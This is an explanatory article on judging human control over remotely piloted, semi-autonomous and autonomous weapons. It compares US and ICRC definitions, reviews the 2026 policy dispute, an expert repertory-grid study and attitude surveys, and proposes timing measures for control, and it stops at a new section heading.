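# Judging human control over remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons: timing, operator distance and embodiment

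## What remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons are

Armed forces now use many uncrewed weapons. People fly some from a nearby trench or from another continent, others steer themselves for part of the flight, and a few search for a target and attack it without anyone approving that particular attack. Lawyers and defence ministries usually classify these weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A remotely piloted aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies over a data link, and a person also decides on any use of its weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention.

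Classifying these weapons matters because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people, who must make the decisions it requires and answer for them. A weapon's class gives only a first indication of how much control a person keeps. Experts who compare these systems also look at when the person can intervene, how far the operator is from the machine, and whether the system has a physical body.

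### One attack in three versions

Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar. A person or machine has to find the radar, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the result. The table shows who or what typically performs each step.

| Step | Remotely piloted aircraft | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, using the aircraft's sensors | Operator, sometimes with software that flags candidates | The weapon |
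| Identify | Crew and analysts | Operator, sometimes with a suggestion from software | The weapon, by matching sensor data to a stored profile |
| Select | Crew or commander | Operator or commander | The weapon |
| Approve | A person with authority, for this radar | A person with authority, for this radar or a group that includes it | A commander, before launch, for whatever fits the profile |
| Strike | Crew releases a missile | Software steers the weapon to the target | The weapon |
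| Assess | Crew, if the aircraft stays overhead | Often another crew or sensor | Another crew or sensor |

Every column includes a human approval, but people approve different things. The crew of the remotely piloted aircraft sees this radar on screen when it receives permission to fire. The commander who launches an autonomous weapon permits an attack on any object in the area that matches the target profile, and may never learn that a family parked its car beside the radar after launch. An assessor can learn much less from the strike itself than from the approval, because a homing missile steers itself to the target no matter who fired it.

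### Four systems

Four systems span most of the range. Satellite-linked armed aircraft such as the Reaper, a large American drone that can stay in the air for many hours, are at one end. Their pilots fly by stick and rudder, though sometimes from the other side of the globe, according to CNAS's *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), a short piece from a Washington think tank.

The short-range attack drone is much smaller and cheaper. An operator guides it by video link towards a vehicle or position, and onboard software then takes over the final approach, a function called terminal guidance. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine now work this way over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

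A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Anti-radar versions, such as the Israeli Harpy, search for radar transmissions and dive on their source. The crew chooses the area and the launch time, and the munition finds the radar.

The last system is a self-spreading cyber-attack agent, a program that copies itself from computer to computer and does damage where it finds the configuration its makers specified. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Security researchers uncovered it in 2010.

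### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Most of the current argument concerns the official definitions in Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). The present edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and keeps this definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous under the directive even if a supervisor is watching and can override it.

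The directive's semi-autonomous category covers weapons intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software in these weapons may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as an operator still chooses the targets. The policy applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions on armed platforms, including remotely operated ones, so it covers remotely piloted aircraft that have such functions.

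The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, published its own definition of autonomous weapons in 2021. Under this definition, a person activates or launches the weapon, which then triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

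Both definitions count the anti-radar munition as an autonomous weapon and exclude the Reaper. They also exclude the attack drone if its operator has locked it on to one particular vehicle. They differ when the operator selects a group of targets. If an operator fires a homing missile at the column of vehicles on a certain road, the missile can count as semi-autonomous under the directive because the operator has selected a specific group, even though the missile's seeker determines which vehicle it hits. By the ICRC's test, the same missile looks autonomous, or close to it, because the user does not know the specific target. A weapons reviewer who applies only the American definition could overlook the step at which the missile selects a vehicle.

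A subtler difference is that the American definition uses the word "can" and so concerns what a weapon is able to do, while the ICRC's describes what happens in the attack. Under the American definition, a drone with a search-and-attack mode therefore counts as autonomous even when its operator leaves that mode off.

The two also cover different weapons. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the directive excludes them. The directive also excludes cyber weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted this exclusion in the first edition, and it remains in the second. A Stuxnet-like agent that finds, selects and damages its target with no person involved after release therefore falls outside the directive's definition. It does not fit easily within the ICRC's either, which refers to sensors and force.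 The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has actively used armed drones.

### Why one aircraft fits several descriptions

These labels describe whole weapons, but autonomy is a property of particular functions, so one weapon can fit several labels during a single mission. A crew may hand-fly an aircraft after take-off, let the autopilot follow waypoints to the search area, take back the controls for the attack, and rely on an automatic routine to bring the aircraft home if the satellite link fails. The mix of human and automatic control also differs between aircraft with the same label. The US Air Force calls both the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, "remotely piloted aircraft", yet the Global Hawk is largely automated and a person directs it with a keyboard and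 mouse. CNAS considers it less clear that the label fits the Global Hawk.

In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) try to clarify the terminology by defining three kinds of system. Automatic systems execute set functions in response to defined inputs and do not interpret context. Remote systems need a person to control the platform from a distance, though they may contain automatic parts such as stabilisation or target tracking. Autonomous systems interpret their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal, including responses that nobody programmed in advance. Annett and colleagues accept that real systems mix all three, but worry about the consequences when a label hides the mixture. A commander who hears that a drone is "autonomous" may trust it to keep working under jamming when it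 depends on its data link, while one who hears "remotely operated" may not expect it to pick a target.

They recommend dropping the label for the whole platform and stating, for each subsystem, which functions are automatic, which a person controls remotely and which are autonomous. This is sound advice for anyone assessing a weapon, and the table above does something similar for a single attack. Their definition of "autonomous" is more troublesome, because they want a common vocabulary but add another meaning to those already in use. An anti-radar munition that compares signals with a fixed library generates no novel responses, so by their definition it appears to be merely automatic, like the mines and missile interceptors they give as examples. Under Directive 3000.09 it is plainly autonomous, because it selects and engages targets.

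### The loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms. A human is "in the loop" when they must approve each attack, "on the loop" when they can supervise and override the system, and "out of the loop" when nobody has a part in the attack after activation. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that runs through the six steps.

The terms leave out most of what an assessor needs. They do not specify which step the person takes part in. With the attack drone, the operator is in the loop when choosing the vehicle, but may be on the loop or out of it over the last 500 metres, depending on whether the link survives and the software accepts an abort command. The terms also do not cover what the person can see or how long the person has to decide, so an officer who confirms a target in a few seconds from a single blurred image still counts as in the loop. They do not distinguish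 between approving one object and approving everything in a district that fits a description.

Before its 2023 revision, the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons required a demanding review by senior officials, with some exemptions. CSIS noted at the time that the directive neither banned these weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in department policy. The standard in the 2023 edition is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open what is appropriate for a given weapon.

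### The 2026 dispute over the American definitions

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new edition of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to issue it and called for a review every year after that. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) The department had not released the revision by the end of September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and no news of a release had appeared by early December. The January 2023 version is therefore still the published text.

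The argument over what should change began at once. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego feared the department would move too fast and take people out of the decision to kill. A Defense Department official replied that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which engage targets with no further input from an operator. The statement can be true if "in the loop" means that somebody launched the weapon, but then the phrase no longer distinguishes the Reaper from the anti-radar munition.

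NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision, seen by Bloomberg reporters, of the manual on how American forces decide what to fire at. The manual describes current practice as "in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes systems in which AI would initiate them "with human monitoring", an arrangement usually called on the loop. The chapter does not amend the directive, but it makes the official's reassurance look less settled.

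Specialists disagree about how much the definitions need to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update and treats the lack of any agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. Annett and colleagues want a standard lexicon that also defines "automatic" and "remote". Michael Horowitz, whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He said possible changes worried him less because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would rather see Congress write the human role in decisions on force into law. The Senate's draft defence bill moves in that direction. It would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define what that judgment would involve.

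The existing definitions have at least one gap. They classify weapons, but a growing share of the machine's contribution comes earlier, from software that suggests targets to people. NOTUS reports that troops have used commercial AI models such as Anthropic's Claude to help identify likely targets in the war with Iran. Neither such a model nor the aircraft that drops the bomb "selects and engages" targets by itself, so the pair can stay outside the autonomous class no matter how little the person between them checks. The White House memorandum does not close this gap. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed, but does not specify whether the correction must come before the strike.

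### The legal rules and "meaningful human control"

Three rules of international humanitarian law govern attacks with any of these weapons. Distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

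Many campaigners think these rules should be supplemented by a requirement for "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. By May 2014 it was a major theme when governments met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons. Its supporters worried that nobody might be accountable if a malfunctioning weapon struck the wrong people. They also thought that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment, which a person should make even if a machine could do it lawfully. Finally, they worried that a failure in an autonomous weapon could repeat itself across many targets before anyone stopped it.

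The phrase "meaningful human control" spread without an agreed definition, and Horowitz and Scharre warned that it only shifted the argument to what "meaningful" means. They give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. They count this as meaningful human control, so in their view neither speed nor reliance on machines can rule it out. Several bodies have since proposed fuller standards, but these differ.

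People disagree about whether this vague phrase adds anything to the law. Some read it as a design principle that helps people obey existing rules, while others read it as a further legal requirement, on a par with distinction and proportionality. Under the second reading, an anti-radar munition could strike a lawful target, harm no civilians and still be illegal, so governments that build autonomous weapons have reason to resist it. According to *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian account of a Newsweek report, the United States argued in a paper for the Geneva talks of November 2026 that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and makes a binding treaty unnecessary, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

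## How experts compare these systems

Lawyers, engineers, philosophers and officers who debate human control often use different words for the same thing. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, may consider an operator's awareness of the situation essential to control, while a software developer may not see why it matters. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince, in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), think this lack of common concepts is one reason the debate has made so little progress. They showed experts a set of systems and asked how the systems differed, rather than proposing another definition. The differences that several experts raised include timing of control, operator distance and embodiment (whether a system acts through a physical body or only as software).

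### How the interviews worked

The researchers used the repertory grid technique, which George Kelly published in 1955 as part of a theory of personality. It is based on the idea that people understand things through contrasts, so an interviewer learns what someone means by "hot" only by finding out what they consider its opposite. The interviewer presents three examples and asks which two are alike and different from the third. The answer gives a construct, which is a scale with two opposite poles, and the participant then rates every example on it. Unlike a questionnaire, this method didn't limit the experts to the researchers' categories, and it produced more countable data than an open conversation would have.

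Twelve experts took part, all from Australia or the Netherlands and all with more than ten years of relevant experience. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering and artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and one in the military. Twelve is a normal number for a repertory grid study, which takes a lot of each participant's time. Earlier repertory grid studies of teachers had between six and twelve participants.

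Each expert compared the same eight systems:

- an ordinary car with a human driver
- a Reaper, flown by a pilot and a sensor operator
- an anti-radar loitering munition
- an anti-personnel mini drone, a fictional weapon that searches for one person by facial recognition and kills them
- a general-purpose robot that follows written instructions through a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT
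- a robotic "teammate", which the interviewer illustrated with a clip from a *Terminator* film
- a cyber-attack agent modelled on Stuxnet
- a "cogwar" (cognitive warfare) agent that spreads false stories on social media and learns which ones persuade people

The list includes no short-range attack drone with terminal guidance. Its closest examples of a handover between person and machine are the two robots, which receive orders and then act on them.

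The interviews ran from March to May 2024 and lasted about two hours each. The experts first practised by comparing animals. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, for example, they might pair the cat and the dog as suitable pets. The interviewer then read out a description of each system, presented the systems in threes, and asked the expert to pair two of each three "from a perspective of control in a socio-technical system". A socio-technical system includes the people, the organisation and the surroundings as well as the machine, and a diagram on the table encouraged the experts to think about all of these. The experts then rated all eight systems from 1 to 5 on each of their constructs. The researchers added one scale of their own, from morally permissible to morally wrong, and at the end asked the experts to explain their ratings.

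### One expert's ratings

The paper prints the first rows of one expert's grid. These are the ratings for four of the eight systems.

| Scale (1 to 5) | Reaper | Anti-radar loitering munition | Anti-personnel mini drone | Cyber-attack agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral permissibility (high to low) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Control moment (continuous to prior) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Domain of operation (physical to virtual) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
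| Situational awareness (high to low) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Moral sensitivity (high to low) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Task load (high to low) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Context of use (narrow to broad) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

This expert rates the Reaper and the loitering munition 4 points apart on control moment, the maximum possible. The Reaper's crew can act throughout the mission, while the munition's crew can act only before launch. The two weapons have the same rating on the physical or virtual domain scale. The cyber-attack agent is 4 points from the Reaper on both scales. It therefore has the same control moment rating as the munition, and the domain scale is needed to tell them apart.

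The moral ratings follow neither scale. This expert gives the Reaper and the loitering munition the same moral rating, 2, although they are at opposite ends of the timing scale. The munition and the mini drone have identical ratings for timing, domain and task load, yet the mini drone gets a 5, the worst moral rating available. The munition attacks radars and the mini drone attacks people, which may fully explain the difference. A single grid cannot settle this, but it gives a reason not to treat the timing of human control as a measure of how acceptable a weapon is.

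The row for situational awareness is easy to misread. It rates awareness lowest for the Reaper, whose crew watches live video, and highest for a mini drone that nobody controls after launch. These ratings make little sense for the operator, but much more if the expert meant the machine's own awareness of its surroundings, since the Reaper's crew interprets the video while the mini drone scans faces for a match. Another expert could use the same term for what the human needs to know, and the two would then appear to disagree about the Reaper when they were rating different things.

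The paper also numbers the mini drone inconsistently. It is element 3 in the explanation of the grid, but fourth in the list of systems and element 4 in the results. The table above follows the list. Treating it as element 3 would not change the comparisons of timing and domain, because the third and fourth systems have equal ratings on both. It would swap their moral ratings, giving the munition a 5 and the mini drone a 2. The expert is unlikely to have meant this, because the group as a whole considered the mini drone one of the two most objectionable systems.

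### From 156 constructs to 17

The twelve experts produced 156 constructs and 1,248 individual ratings. Many constructs expressed the same idea in different words, so one researcher proposed a way of grouping them, another refined it, and they repeated this until they agreed. They placed 111 constructs in 17 groups of at least two. Another 26 were unique to one expert, such as whether a system was airborne or land-based. The researchers set aside the remaining 19 because the meaning was unclear and the expert had probably found a better term elsewhere in the interview.

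Van Diggelen and colleagues measured how much vocabulary the experts shared by comparing them in pairs. For each pair, they divided the number of constructs both experts had used by the number at least one had used, then averaged the results over all 66 pairs. Scores could range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). The average was 0.1755, about what two experts would score if they each named ten constructs and shared three (3 divided by 17). The researchers knew of no other repertory grid study that had used this measure, so they could not tell whether the score was unusual. It is still low for specialists discussing the same eight systems, although the diagram had encouraged them to range widely.

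They also measured how far the experts disagreed when they did use the same scale. For each system, they took the standard deviation of all the ratings in a group, which is a measure of how spread out the ratings are. They then averaged the eight results:

D = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / 8

Here s₁ is the standard deviation for the first system, s₂ for the second, and so on. If the experts all agreed on each system's rating, D would be 0. If the ratings for each system were spread evenly from 1 to 5, D would be about 1.4.

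| Shared construct | Poles | Mentions | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low / high | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | Non-kinetic / kinetic effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous / set and forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Virtual / physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Hard / easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop / out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
| Military status | Military / civilian | 6 | 0.9 |
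| Situation awareness | Human requires high / low awareness | 6 | 1.1 |
| Operator-system proximity | Close / far | 6 | 0.7 |
| Command abstraction | Precise / open instructions | 6 | 1.0 |
| Lethality | Non-lethal / lethal | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive / sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training | Limited / much training needed | 3 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Part / not part of the team | 3 | 2.1 |
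| Regulation | Low / high | 3 | 0.6 |
| Predictability of environment | Predictable / unpredictable | 2 | 0.7 |
| Abortability | Always abortable / very limited abort window | 2 | 0.6 |

The number of mentions is a count of constructs, not of the experts who raised them. Autonomy has 16 mentions from twelve experts because some of them raised it more than once in different words. Timing has 12 mentions, but not every expert brought it up, since no construct appeared in all twelve interviews. Operator distance has 6 mentions, so at most half of the experts raised it.

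The experts mentioned autonomy more often than any other construct, and it was among those they agreed on least. Its disagreement of 1.3 is only a little lower than evenly scattered ratings would give. Disagreement was about half as large for timing (0.7), embodiment (0.6) and operator-system proximity (0.7). These three are the only constructs in the table with at least six mentions and a disagreement of 0.7 or less, although the cut-off is arbitrary and human involvement just misses it at 0.8. Lethality has the lowest disagreement but only four mentions. Abortability has only two, too few to distinguish agreement from chance.

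The experts therefore agreed more closely when rating a given system on the three narrower scales than on autonomy, so those scales are useful for describing a weapon to a colleague from another field. Two reviewers may disagree over whether a loitering munition is "highly autonomous" because one is thinking about how it selects targets and the other about how simple its software is. They are less likely to disagree over whether its crew can still intervene after launch.

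In a separate analysis, Van Diggelen and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method that combines many scales into a few, to see which systems the experts had rated alike overall. The first two combined scales accounted for 70% of the variation across all 156 constructs. Plotted on these two scales, the language-model robot was close to the teammate, and the loitering munition was close to the mini drone. The two software agents were also near each other, but less close. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the shared constructs, the first two combined scales accounted for 73.6% of the variation. In this second plot, embodiment clearly separated the Reaper from the cogwar agent, while operator distance hardly separated them. The usefulness of each scale therefore depends on which systems an assessor is comparing. The researchers then arranged the shared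 constructs in a design map for engineers.

### What the experts thought was wrong

Moral permissibility was the only scale on which every expert rated every system. On average, the experts considered the cogwar agent the most morally wrong and the anti-personnel mini drone almost as bad, but their opinions of individual systems varied widely.

Most of the experts objected to the cogwar agent because it targets large numbers of citizens, its effects are highly unpredictable, and it interferes with how people think. One of them said, "You cannot mess with someone's brain!" The agent came out worst even though it has no body and fires nothing, which is a problem for any ranking of systems by physical danger.

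The experts disagreed about the mini drone. Some thought using it would be highly immoral because facial recognition is too unreliable, though better software might one day remove that objection. Others saw no fundamental difference between the mini drone and the anti-radar munition, presumably because both search for a match to a stored profile and attack it without further approval. Anyone who holds the second view has to condemn both weapons or accept both, and their choice will depend on whether they think it matters that one of the profiles is a human face.

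Experts were similarly split over the robots, although they agreed about how the robots take orders. Some thought that working with a robot as a team made the robot more permissible, since people would stay closely involved in its decisions. Others worried that the loose instructions used in such teamwork could hide an immoral order. For example, a soldier who tells a robot to "secure the building" has not said what it may do to the people inside.

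Several experts said they needed to know more before they could judge, such as how the algorithm had been tested and under what conditions an army would use it. This is a fair criticism of the exercise, because the legality of an attack depends on the target, the surroundings and the expected harm, and a one-page description of a weapon includes little of this.

### How much the agreement can bear

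The study's participants compared systems with control in mind, but nobody asked them to rate how much control a person had over each system. The study therefore cannot show that human control consists of timing, distance and embodiment. A scale may separate systems very well and have nothing to do with control. For example, almost anyone could tell a drone from a computer virus, even if both were under perfect control.

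The moral ratings can't fill the gap either. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise against looking for the constructs whose ratings rise and fall with moral wrongness. With only eight systems, a strong correlation could easily be accidental, and it would not show causation. Moral permissibility also differs from control, since a crew could have complete control over a Reaper and use it to bomb a hospital.

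The experts may have given similar ratings for timing and distance because the interviewer had already described these features to them. The interviewer told every expert that nobody can control the loitering munition after take-off, that the mini drone is also a fire-and-forget weapon, and that the makers of the cyber-attack agent could neither control nor retract it after release. The interviewer also said that the Reaper's operators may be thousands of kilometres away. The descriptions were much less explicit about how autonomous each system was, so the experts had to work that out for themselves.

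The choice of systems also affects which features experts mention. The interviewer asked only for differences, so a feature that all eight systems shared would have gone unmentioned, however important it was for control. Embodiment came up often in this set of six physical systems and two virtual ones, but it probably would never have come up if all eight had been aircraft.

How the researchers grouped the constructs also affects the comparison with autonomy. "Autonomy" is a broad heading, and the 16 constructs under it may have included several distinct ideas. Some of the disagreement could then have arisen because the experts were answering different questions, as with situational awareness. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have grouped some constructs in ways the participants did not have in mind. They also had to reverse some scales on which experts had put the poles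 in the opposite order, which required judging what each expert meant. But if the heading was too broad, that is another reason to avoid it when describing a weapon.

Another weakness is that each disagreement figure includes only the experts who thought of that construct. At least half of the experts never rated the systems on operator distance, so the figure of 0.7 measures agreement only among those who mentioned it. The others may have thought distance irrelevant, or used it without saying so.

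The group was small and had only one member from the military. The researchers accept that the people they chose may hold views untypical of their fields, and they recommend surveys, in-depth interviews and comparative case studies as a check. A direct test of the three scales would give every participant the same list of scales, add a rating for human control, and vary one feature of a weapon at a time. Existing surveys of attitudes come closest to varying features in this way.

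### Attitudes among Dutch defence staff

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, ran an experiment that varied the weapon but kept the outcome the same. Respondents read about a convoy heading to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, with an armed drone overhead. The drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed with four people and what appear to be large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children playing near the road.

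One group read that the drone was "human operated" and another that it was "autonomous". A third group read about an autonomous drone that deliberates between options and weighs the pros and cons before it attacks. Everyone then rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "the actions of the drone worry me", on a scale from 0 to 100.

The first sample was 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 military and 90 civilian. They worried more about the two versions of the autonomous drone (average scores of 67 and 72) than about the human-operated one (53). They also thought the human-operated drone showed more respect for human dignity, though it scored only 36, against 24 and 28 for the others. They trusted and supported it more. They saw no difference in harm or fairness, which is reasonable given that the same nine people died in every version.

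The second sample was 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It was not a Dutch sample, so the two groups differ in nationality as well as in whether they work in defence. These civilians also worried more about the autonomous drones (66 and 70, against 58 for the human-operated drone) and supported the human-operated drone more. However, they saw no difference between the drones on dignity and trust.

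The defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more than the autonomous ones, while the online civilians did the reverse. Verdiesen and colleagues found the defence staff's result surprising, but the wording of the statement may explain it. The statement read "the drone is to blame for the action" and did not mention an operator or commander. Some respondents may have taken "the drone" to include its crew, and blamed the people they knew to be there. Others may have meant the machine alone. The researchers had not tested whether their questions measured what they were supposed to, so the blame scores are weak evidence about who people think should answer for an attack.

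The worry about autonomous drones is the firmer finding, since it appeared in both samples. It shows that people react to who or what makes the decision even when the consequences are identical, but not which feature of the autonomous drone they reacted to. The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop after launch, but the story did not say whether anyone could stop this one or where the human operator was sitting. A respondent could have imagined an autonomous drone with a supervisor and an abort button, or one with neither. The experiment therefore did not test timing or operator distance, and it did not test embodiment because both drones were physical.

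In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022), two panels of people from military operations, foreign policy, non-governmental organisations and industry considered several ways of using an autonomous weapon in one scenario. Their views of which options were acceptable changed after they discussed the values involved. The moral ratings in the repertory grid study came from individual interviews, without such discussion, so they may be first reactions more than settled judgments.

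### Attitudes in Estonia

*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024) provides Estonian evidence from interviews with 18 military experts, held between July and September 2021. The experts were not asked to rate anything. Fourteen were officers, from second lieutenant to lieutenant general, two were non-commissioned officers and two were civil servants. Eight had some familiarity with operating unmanned ground vehicles, while the other ten had no thorough knowledge of robotics or AI. The interviewers deliberately left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined and encouraged the experts to treat them as synonyms. This let the experts speak freely but makes their answers hard to apply to a particular class of weapon.

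Nearly all the experts doubted that a machine could reliably distinguish military targets from civilians, especially in a city, where fighters may blend in with the population. A few pointed out that soldiers also make mistakes when tired or under stress, and that a machine without these weaknesses might identify some targets better. Even so, most thought a person must make the final decision. Experts with hands-on experience of unmanned systems were more optimistic about them, and senior officers were among the most sceptical.

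These experts clearly held that the commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does, and that the engineer and the manufacturer are not. By this standard, the officer who launches an anti-radar munition is as responsible as the officer who approves a Reaper strike, even though the first can do nothing once the munition is in the air. A commander could be held responsible for a decision the weapon made after the commander could no longer intervene, so asking who is responsible cannot replace asking how much control that person had during the attack.

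Pekarev compared these interviews with six online focus groups, held in spring 2021 with 53 ordinary citizens. The citizens watched a short film in which an armed ground vehicle engages an enemy armoured vehicle after a remote operator activates it. Like the experts, they wanted people to keep making life-and-death decisions, and they held the person who gives the order responsible. They also tended to think that whether a weapon is ethical depends on what it is used for.

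They generally favoured autonomous systems over troops for defending Estonia, because this could save soldiers' lives, but if Estonia were attacked they would rather face human soldiers than robots. Their preference depended on which side used the system, which would be difficult to place on any of the 17 scales. The van Diggelen experts judged their systems without knowing who would use them or against whom, and some of their disagreement about permissibility may come from different assumptions about this.

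All the Estonian conversations took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Pekarev suggests the experts and citizens may have agreed so closely because the subject was new and complex to both, and he expects their views to diverge as the weapons become more familiar.

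## Judging when a human exercises control

The experts' timing scale, from continuous control to "set and forget", gives a reviewer only a rough idea of a particular weapon. In van Diggelen and colleagues' grid, the anti-radar munition and the cyber-attack agent share an extreme rating, yet the munition can search for two hours at most, while the agent may keep spreading for years. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs intermediate steps on the scale and some figures in minutes and seconds.

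### From continuous steering to "set and forget"

The table divides the scale into five steps. Its third column shows what happens if the person does nothing, whether from tiredness, distraction or a broken link.

| Step | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous steering | Flies the aircraft or guides the weapon throughout | No attack | Reaper crew approaching a target |
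| Approval of each attack | Permits an attack on a particular target | No attack | Attack drone operator choosing a vehicle |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches, and can stop the attack | The attack goes ahead | The same operator during the final approach, if the link holds |
| Limits set before launch | Fixes the target type, the area and the search time | The weapon attacks any match within those limits | Anti-radar loitering munition |
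| Set and forget | Specifies a target type and releases the weapon | The weapon attacks any match, wherever and whenever it finds one | Self-spreading cyber-attack agent |

If the human does nothing, the attack is prevented in the first two rows and goes ahead in the other three. Sales brochures may describe both arrangements as "human oversight", but if the officer falls asleep, an attack that needs the officer's approval waits, while every attack goes ahead if the officer only has a veto.

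A supervisor can still respond to events nobody foresaw, such as a bus stopping beside the target, while people who set limits before launch can only allow for what they expect. Even so, limits make a large difference. The munition's crew enters one radar signature and chooses the area, and the search ends after two hours. The makers of the cyber-attack agent chose the kind of machine it would damage, but not where it would travel or when it would stop. The experts were told that the makers could still make it more contagious if it failed to reach its target.

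Many weapons fit different rows at different stages of an attack. The short-range attack drone fits the first row at first, the second when its operator chooses a vehicle, and the third during the final approach if the operator can still abort. The label "human-controlled" is accurate for most of the flight but doubtful for the last few seconds. A reviewer should note which row applies at each stage and pay most attention to the one that applies just before the strike.

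### Three times to ask for

Manufacturers and military units can describe the timing of control in several ways, some more flattering than others. A reviewer should ask for three separate figures:

- the decision-to-strike time, from the last human decision about the attack to the strike itself
- the abort window, the period in which a person can still stop an attack already under way
- the active time, the total time for which the weapon can attack after someone activates it

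Suppose a crew launches a munition at noon. It can search for two hours, it has no radio receiver, and it finds and hits a radar at 12:25. The decision-to-strike time is 25 minutes, the abort window is zero and the active time is up to two hours. Now suppose the munition has a radio link and stops searching unless a person renews its permission every 20 minutes. Its active time is still up to two hours, but the decision-to-strike time cannot exceed 20 minutes. The abort window depends on how long before impact the munition reports that it has found something.

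When a weapon searches for its target, nobody knows the time between the human decision and the strike until the weapon strikes. A reviewer judging the weapon beforehand should assume the longest possible time, which is the whole time the weapon is active unless someone must renew the permission.

The next table gives rough figures for the four systems. They are based on the illustrative assumptions that the Reaper's missile flies for 30 seconds towards a laser spot, which the crew can move away from the target, and that the attack drone covers its last 500 metres at 100 km/h.

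| System | Longest decision-to-strike time | Abort window | Active time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper's missile | 30 seconds | Most of the 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Short-range attack drone, final approach | 18 seconds | Between 0 and 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | 2 hours | None after launch | 2 hours |
| Self-spreading cyber-attack agent | Months or years | None after release | No fixed end |

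An operator can use only part of an abort window, because noticing the problem, deciding what to do and sending a command all take time, and signal delay or a lost link can take up the rest. An abort window of zero matters less when the strike follows within seconds of the decision, because little can change in that time. It may be impossible to stop either the attack drone or the munition, but the munition's crew has to predict the state of the target area up to two hours ahead.

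### How much can change in two hours

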